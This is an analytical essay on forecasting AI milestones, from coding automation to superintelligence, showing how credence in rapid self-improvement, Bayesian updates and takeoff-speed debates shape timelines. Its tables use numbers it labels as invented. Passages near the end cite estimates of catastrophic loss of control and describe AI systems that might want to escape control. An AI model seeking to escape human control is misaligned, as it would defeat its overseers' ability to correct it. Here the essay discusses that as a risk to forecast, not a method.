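By the time feedback is strong, it can speed up only the work that remains. Most of the work needed for an Automated Coder comes before that point, but most of the work needed for superintelligence probably comes after it. The table uses invented chances of reaching each milestone by 2035.

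| Milestone | With rapid self-improvement | Without it | Forecast at 10% credence | Forecast at 90% credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | 85% | 80% | 81% | 85% |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 80% | 65% | 67% | 79% |
| Superintelligence | 70% | 10% | 16% | 64% |
| Economic transformation | 35% | 15% | 17% | 33% |

The same change in credence moves the forecast for superintelligence by 48 points and the forecast for the Automated Coder by four. The singularity hypothesis therefore matters little when forecasting when AI will take over programming, but it may matter more than anything else when forecasting superintelligence.

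Economic transformation falls in between because it also depends on construction, regulation and how quickly firms change. A forecaster who thinks superintelligence would quickly overcome those obstacles should put the two numbers in the bottom row further apart.

### Why averaging two medians fails

The weighted average of two medians is usually not the median of the combined forecast. If the median is 2030 with rapid self-improvement and 2070 without it, a forecaster with a credence of 50% who applies the same weights to these dates gets 2050, but the combined median may be earlier or later, as another invented example shows.

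| Chance of the milestone by | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | 2050 | 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With rapid self-improvement | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| Without it | 5% | 12% | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| Average at 50% credence | 28% | 46% | 55% | 65% | 74% |

The combined forecast reaches 50% in about 2037, thirteen years before the average of the medians, and gives the milestone a 65% chance of arriving by 2050. The early forecast puts nearly all its probability before 2040, so the combined forecast needs only a little probability from the later one to reach 50%.

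The median also shifts unevenly as credence rises. Raising credence from 10% to 50% brings the median forward by 26 years, from about 2063 to 2037, but raising it from 50% to 90% brings it forward by only six more, to 2031. Someone whose median moves by decades may therefore have changed their credence in self-improvement no more than someone whose median moves by a few years.

### Updating on an observed speed-up

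New evidence should change a forecaster's credence according to how much more likely that evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose she starts with a credence of 30%. With the original chances of 80% if the hypothesis is true and 30% if it is false, her forecast is 45%. She then learns that AI is speeding up research at a leading company. She thinks she had a 60% chance of seeing a speed-up this large by now if AI is heading for rapid self-improvement, and a 20% chance if it isn't.

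The observation is three times as likely under the hypothesis, so she multiplies her odds by three, from 3:7 to 9:7. Her credence is now about 56%, and her forecast becomes 0.56 × 80% + 0.44 × 30%, or about 58%.

If she had looked for a speed-up and found none, her credence should have fallen to about 18% and her forecast to about 39%. Before looking, she thought there was a 32% chance of finding one. Weighted by those chances, the two possible forecasts average 45%, which is where she started. They should average to her starting forecast, because a forecaster who expects the next report to raise her estimate should raise it before the report arrives.

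Choosing the factor of three is the hardest part. Someone who thinks companies would get a one-off gain from coding agents whether or not progress later accelerates by itself might choose 1.5. Someone who thinks software research normally runs short of computing power before AI can help much might choose five. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, mostly thanks to AI, doesn't include an estimate of this factor.

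Counting related evidence separately would raise her credence far too much. Anthropic's benchmark scores, its employees' reports and METR's assessment all describe the same company over the same year. If she treated them as three independent observations and tripled her odds for each, her credence would reach 92%. She should estimate one factor for all three together.

Mother Jones reports that OpenAI published richer data than METR had been able to, and found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a metric similar to the main one METR used. Suppose the forecaster thinks this result is half as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Her credence falls from 56% to 39%, and her forecast from 58% to about 50%. A forecaster who updated on Anthropic's result should also update on OpenAI's, though the two results don't cancel, since the companies may differ.

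Her conditional forecasts may need to change too. A speed-up brings milestones closer even if it later fades, so seeing one might raise her conditional forecasts from 80% and 30% to 85% and 40%. With a credence of 56%, her overall forecast would then be 65%. Davidson reacted to METR's report partly in this way, shortening his timelines a great deal but becoming only moderately more confident that the acceleration would last.

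### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

To choose these factors, a forecaster needs a view about what the lead-up to self-improvement would look like. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this at length in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias.

Yudkowsky argued that evolution produced human brains, and people used them to build up science and technology, but could not redesign the brains themselves. An AI that could rewrite itself would not have this limit, in his view. He therefore thought that past growth rates were a poor guide, and that a single project might go from modest abilities to overwhelming ones before anyone else could react.

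Hanson argued from base rates. Many people took part in the farming and industrial revolutions, and useful discoveries spread among them. He thought most progress came from many small improvements, so no one project was likely to outgrow the rest of the world. He also thought people should trust a theory about an unprecedented case only after it had worked on past ones.

One of Hanson's examples was Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who tried to build tools that would make his own team better at building tools. The team had remarkable ideas, but it did not outpace the rest of the industry. The example shows that a feedback loop can exist but be weak, though Engelbart's tools helped human engineers rather than replacing them.

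Hanson's argument is better evidence about whether one project would pull ahead than about whether growth would speed up, because his own analysis of growth modes predicts an economy that doubles in weeks. Yudkowsky's mechanism is a reason to expect a departure from the historical pattern, but it doesn't provide a measured rate. A forecaster can use the historical record to choose an initial credence and the proposed mechanism to decide which observations should change it.

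*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map disagreements about the risks of AI, compares four views. It distinguishes between an intelligence explosion, which is caused by feedback, and a sudden jump around human-level AI, which doesn't require feedback.

| View | Intelligence explosion? | Sudden jump without self-improvement? | Economic growth after human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|
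| Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes | Accelerates without any significant slower doublings first |
| Christiano | Yes | No | Accelerates, with full doublings of about a year along the way |
| Hanson | No | No | Doubles every few weeks or months |
| Sceptic | No | No | Doubles every few years or more slowly |

"Rapid self-improvement" therefore covers at least two quite different forecasts, and rejecting it is compatible with two more. The mixture rule works with any number of views. A forecaster who assigns these four views credences of 10%, 30%, 10% and 50% can multiply each credence by the chance of the milestone under that view and add the results.

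### Gradual and sudden takeoffs predict different signs

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, set out the gradual view in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, so if he is right, the economy would look extraordinary well before its fastest growth.

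His main reason was that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse. Companies would have a strong incentive to use the slightly worse system, so it would already have large effects. Likewise, AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before AI that is excellent at it, and should already speed up research somewhat.

People who expect a sudden takeoff reply that a technology can be of little use until its last essential part is in place. An aeroplane with only 90% of the parts it needs can't fly. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* gives the example of whole brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a particular brain on a computer, which would probably be of little use until it was nearly complete. If AI research depends on a similar final piece, the years before it is found might look ordinary.

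Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) warns against waiting for a sign that everyone accepts that AGI is near. In an experiment he describes, smoke entered a room where students were filling in forms. Three-quarters of those alone reported it, but only a tenth did when two actors beside them ignored it. A fire alarm helps partly because it makes reacting socially acceptable. Yudkowsky argues that nothing will do this for AGI, because experts will keep disagreeing until very late.

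He also pointed out that inventors can misjudge their own progress. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, and two years later the brothers flew. Examples like this show that an expert's sense that success is far off is weak evidence, but they can't show that AGI is near, since many other inventors have thought success was far off and been right.

Even without an alarm, some observations still count as evidence. Suppose a forecaster assigns a 30% chance to a gradual takeoff in the next ten years, 20% to a sudden one, and 50% to neither. She then sees that world growth is still ordinary. She thinks the chance of seeing this was 40% if a gradual takeoff was coming and 100% in the other two cases.

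| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual takeoff | 30% | 15% |
| Sudden takeoff | 20% | 24% |
| Neither | 50% | 61% |

Observing ordinary growth lowers the total chance of a takeoff from 50% to 39%, while slightly raising the chance of a sudden one. It can't by itself make an early takeoff more likely, though people sometimes imply that it does when they treat the lack of warning as part of the danger.

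Christiano's argument predicts that AI will speed up research before it can do all of it. A forecaster who thinks METR's estimate is right should therefore move mostly towards the gradual version. A sudden takeoff could still follow, but its supporters had less reason to expect AI to help this much before it could replace researchers.

### Does a slow takeoff mean earlier or later dates?

Christiano argued in 2018 that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger effect on the world sooner. Ajeya Cotra writes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that people who expect a slower takeoff probably also expect to wait longer for AI that can fully automate science. These claims can both be right because they hold different things fixed.

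| What stays the same | Effect of a slower takeoff |
|---|---|
| Date of superintelligence | Less capable AI has large effects earlier |
| Date of AGI | Superintelligence arrives later |
| Amount of research needed for AGI | AGI can arrive earlier, because less capable AI helps more along the way |
| Nothing | Later dates, if a slow takeoff is a sign that AI research is difficult |

The first row is closest to Christiano's argument, and the last matches the pattern in Davidson's simulations.

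*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* also links short timelines to a higher chance of a sudden jump. If AGI is close, probably only a few breakthroughs remain, so each must cover a large part of the distance. The last of two equal steps would cover half the remaining distance, while the last of fifty would cover 2%. The argument assumes that breakthroughs are roughly equal in size, which the post describes as a simplification, and it has no settled way of counting them.

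A forecaster who estimates a date and a takeoff speed separately also has to say how they are related. Suppose the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is equally likely to arrive in 2028 or 2040, and superintelligence is equally likely to follow one or nine years later.

| Relationship | Superintelligence by 2030 | Superintelligence by 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| An early SAR always means a short gap | 50% | 50% |
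| The two are unrelated | 25% | 75% |
| An early SAR always means a long gap | 0% | 100% |

All three rows use the same chances for the SAR's date and for the gap. Someone who thinks that easy research would make the SAR arrive early and the gap short would halve their chance of superintelligence by 2030 if they treated the two as unrelated. The near-term risk can therefore depend on how the date and the gap are related, which published medians don't show.

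### How a sceptic should build a timeline

Someone who accepts Thorstad's objections should begin with a forecast in which AI helps with research without causing sustained acceleration. The forecast should include AI's help because his objections don't rule out a modest speed-up. If thirty years of unaided research remain and AI quickly doubles the pace but never increases it further, the wait is about fifteen years.

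Nathan Lambert, who researches open AI models, is sceptical in a way that fits this approach. According to *monday ai radar 18*, he expects "lossy self-improvement", in which AI becomes central to its own development but friction prevents an explosion. As companies add agents and computing power, more of the work gets lost or repeated. In Burtsev's model, this would correspond to gains that shrink from one development cycle to the next.

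The sceptic should then add a small credence in rapid self-improvement. With the original chances of 80% and 30%, a credence of 5% gives a forecast of 32.5%, close to the 30% without it. So a sceptic's date for AGI depends almost entirely on how difficult the remaining research is. Thorstad's objections don't settle that, so someone could accept all of them and still expect AGI in ten years.

Superintelligence needs a separate forecast because Thorstad's strongest arguments concern machines that far surpass people. The sceptic can therefore put a large share of the probability on such machines arriving after 2100 or never. In the invented table of milestones, a 5% credence in rapid self-improvement gives superintelligence a 13% chance of arriving by 2035, while the Automated Coder still gets 80%.

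A sceptic should also decide in advance which observations would raise that 5%. Data from real work is a sensible place to look, and Naam asks forecasters to rely on it now that companies have begun to publish it. If the length of real research tasks that AI can complete started growing as fast as benchmark trends imply, a sceptic who relied on Naam's argument would have to give up much of it.

### How a believer should build one

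Someone who believes the hypothesis also has to start with the time needed to reach strong feedback, which no later explosion can shorten. The chance she then gives the milestone under the hypothesis should rarely be close to 100%, because acceleration might start too late, end after a single growth spurt, or improve programming much more than other skills. If she has 90% credence in the hypothesis and puts that chance at 80%, her forecast is 75%. Raising the 80% to 100% would lift the forecast to 93%, but only by ignoring delays that her own view allows for.

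She also needs a forecast for the case where she is wrong. People who think a lot about intelligence explosions may think less about the alternative, and so choose a probability that is too low or copy one from a survey. An error of twenty points in that forecast changes the result by only two points if her credence is 90%, but by eight if it is 60%.

A forecast should also account for deliberate slowdowns. Suppose the chance of superintelligence within some period is one-third at full speed and 5% with a substantial slowdown. If a slowdown has a 40% chance, the overall probability is 0.6 × 33% + 0.4 × 5%, or about 22%. The full-speed figure assumes no substantial slowdown, so it doesn't answer how likely superintelligence actually is within that period.

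### From capable AI to economic change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the economic effects of AI will take decades. They distinguish between the invention of new AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Each stage has its own limits, so rapid progress in methods doesn't bring equally rapid adoption.

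Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical comparison is electricity. Factories gained little when they replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after owners redesigned buildings and production lines around many small motors, which took about forty years. Firms that adopt AI may likewise have to change how they train staff, divide up work and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where errors are dangerous.

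They don't deny that AI could be transformative. Electricity and the industrial revolution changed almost everything, but over decades. Their argument therefore allows for AGI, as many companies define it, to arrive early and transformative AI to arrive late.

Cotra thinks that many disagreements about AI are now between people who agree that AGI is close but can disagree completely about what comes next. She suggests measuring takeoff by the speed of progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. She imagines that in mid-2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in these fields, and asks how many years of progress at the old human pace would happen in each year after that.

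- On the fast view, AI first improves itself for months while physical technology changes little. The resulting superintelligence then produces, within months or less, inventions that would have taken people centuries.
- On the slow view, AI also has to automate the physical work behind its own production, such as making chips. The effects appear earlier and build up over several years.
- Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect no takeoff. AI might make research modestly faster, or only prevent a slowdown that would have happened without it.

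In economic terms, she contrasts people who expect AI to raise annual growth from 2% to perhaps 2.5% with people who expect something like contact with a far more advanced species. At 2.5%, an economy doubles in 28 years instead of 35. The difference matters a great deal over a century, but 2.5% is still far below Davidson's 30% a year.

Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* estimates the time between AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. It gives a 25% chance that this gap is less than a year, 50% that it is less than four years, and 75% that it is less than ten. The four-year median is shorter than the blog's median for how long human-level AI takes to spread through the economy, so superhuman AI would probably arrive while firms were still adopting human-level AI.

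Rapid self-improvement could shorten the lag between AGI and economic transformation. Suppose AGI arrives in 2030 and the economy would otherwise take 25 years to adopt it, until 2055. If superintelligence arrives in 2034 and makes adoption five times faster, the remaining 21 years take about four, and the transformation is complete in 2038.

Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the fivefold figure, since many of the delays come from people and institutions. If half of the remaining process can't go any faster, the date slips to about 2047. Astral Codex Ten argues that AI won't need government approval for some jobs, and that success there will help it win approval for others. That seems plausible for software and much office work, but less so for surgery or power stations, where evidence from other jobs may not persuade a regulator.

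The electricity comparison is strongest while AI is a tool that existing organisations have to learn to use. If AI systems could run new firms with few or no people, those firms wouldn't need to reorganise, and they might outcompete the old ones. But the new firms would still need land, machines, customers and legal permission. A forecaster can reasonably expect much faster adoption than in the past without expecting it to take only a year.

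### Three revisions in November 2026

Christiano, Cotra and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel all described much faster progress in November 2026 than they had expected. Christiano gave the most numbers. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that his credence in sustained acceleration had risen from 50% to about two-thirds in two months, though he called the data behind it low-confidence. His odds roughly doubled, from 1:1 to 2:1, so he treated the new evidence as about twice as likely if sustained acceleration was coming as if it wasn't. With the illustrative chances of 80% with sustained acceleration and 30% without it, this fairly modest update would raise a forecast from 55% to 63%.

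According to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he cited as evidence AI's performance on research tasks in computer science and mathematics, and METR's and Anthropic's reporting on the pace of progress. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he said AI had produced more advances in mathematics in October than the previous decade had, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way.

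He acknowledged that machine learning is messier and more limited by computing power, but thought the much larger investment in automating it might compensate. The comparison supports some increase in credence, but not a very large one, because mathematics rarely needs computing power for experiments.

Christiano also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one-third if nobody slows development. If superintelligence that soon would require sustained acceleration, these figures imply about a 50% chance of it within a year given sustained acceleration (one-third divided by two-thirds). His forecast is alarming, but it also assigns substantial probability to acceleration that takes longer.

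His estimates of danger rose more than his credence in acceleration. In September, he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three. In November, he thought the one-year risk was closer to 10% than to 1%. If the September risk had come entirely from worlds with sustained acceleration, raising his credence in acceleration from 50% to two-thirds would have raised the one-year risk only from 4% to about 5.3%. He probably also came to expect acceleration sooner or to think it more dangerous, although the November figure is too rough for an exact comparison.

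The change looks larger over a longer period. In 2023, Christiano gave a 15% chance of reaching a similarly extreme level of AI by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. But he was already concerned about the near future before METR's report came out. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* quotes him in October describing "a real chance" that within six to eighteen months people would struggle to prevail against AI systems that wanted to escape control.

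Christiano's new forecast is also hard to reconcile with his 2018 prediction. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output then doubled within a year, no four-year doubling would have come first. The prediction could still hold if the economy responded slowly, with several years of growth near 20% before growth sped up further. Otherwise, his new forecast gives a substantial chance that AI research will speed up gradually but economic growth will jump with little warning.

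In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano says that no quantitative model or reference class can give the probability of an AI takeover, so any figure is a subjective opinion. His numbers can still be useful, but a change from 50% to two-thirds is not a measurement.

Cotra's revision was more conditional. Mother Jones quotes her as writing that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". That naive extrapolation assumes no new bottlenecks, so a forecast should give it some weight alongside scenarios in which progress slows. Zvi quotes her opinion that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. She also agreed with a sceptic that the debate needs far more and better evidence. It is reasonable to take the possibility of superintelligence within a year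 very seriously and still think the public evidence for it is poor.

Patel changed his mind about one step in the argument. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) called himself moderately bearish in the short term and explosively bullish in the long term. He argued that if AI were close to learning as people do, companies would not have to train it separately to use a web browser or build a spreadsheet. Some people replied that automated researchers would solve the problem of learning. He found it "super implausible" that systems without a child's basic ability to learn would solve a problem that human researchers had failed to solve for decades.

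By 13 November 2026, Patel thought AI as good as the best human AI researchers was a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months, as Buntz reports in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* quotes his prediction that AI will at least match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Expecting automated research sooner doesn't fully explain how he got from his earlier view to that forecast. He must also have become more confident that automated researchers could solve the problem of learning, or that AI could reach expert level in every field without solving it.

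Much of his revision also came before METR's report. HotAir's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) quotes an interview from mid-October in which he already thought AI would match people in all cognitive domains in a couple of years. He also described an Anthropic employee who expected AI to beat humans at AI research within nine months but couldn't say why. The employee may have seen unreleased models, but the remark should change anyone's odds only slightly, because optimistic employees might say the same thing whether or not their private evidence was strong.

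These revisions are not three independent judgements. Cotra works at METR, she and Christiano are married, and Patel interviewed Christiano about his forecast. They also reacted to much of the same evidence, as did Lifland and his colleagues.

### Too late, or too far?

Zvi criticises the November revisions on both grounds. His complaint that they came months late applies to anyone who believed the companies' own reports but left them out of their forecast. That person should have expected METR's result whether or not progress would keep accelerating, so it should have changed their forecast little. If they revised it a lot, that suggests the earlier forecast was wrong.

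The complaint is less fair to people who had good reasons to distrust the companies, because METR's access to private data gave them new evidence. It is also harder to apply to Christiano and Patel, who had changed their views before the report.

However, several people changed their minds within days of METR's report, and this resembles the behaviour in Yudkowsky's smoke-filled room. The report may have made it easier for people to say what they already half believed. If so, it worked a little like the fire alarm he said would never come, though sceptics such as Naam did not accept it as one.

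Zvi's *AI #194* argues that catching up explains only part of the change in forecasts, and that some people also moved theirs too far. He considers superintelligence in 2027 a serious possibility but objects to treating it as the expected outcome. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028 even though nobody had deliberately slowed development. He advises people to prepare both for upheaval in 2027 and for a mostly normal world in 2029.

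If 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, people who gave it a high chance should lose some credibility, but not all of it. Zvi compares them with the election forecaster Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a real chance in 2016 when others were 99% sure he would lose. If Trump had lost, Silver would have looked slightly worse than the others, but not foolish.

The same rule used for other updates determines how much trust a forecaster loses. Suppose a reader trusts two forecasters equally, and one gives the SAR a 40% chance of arriving in 2027 while the other gives it 5%. If it doesn't arrive that year, the first had given that outcome a 60% chance and the second 95%, so the reader's trust should shift to 39% in the first and 61% in the second. That would be moderate evidence against forecasters who expect an early explosion. If the SAR does arrive in 2027, the shift is much larger,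 to 89% and 11%, which would be strong evidence against forecasters who had almost ruled it out.
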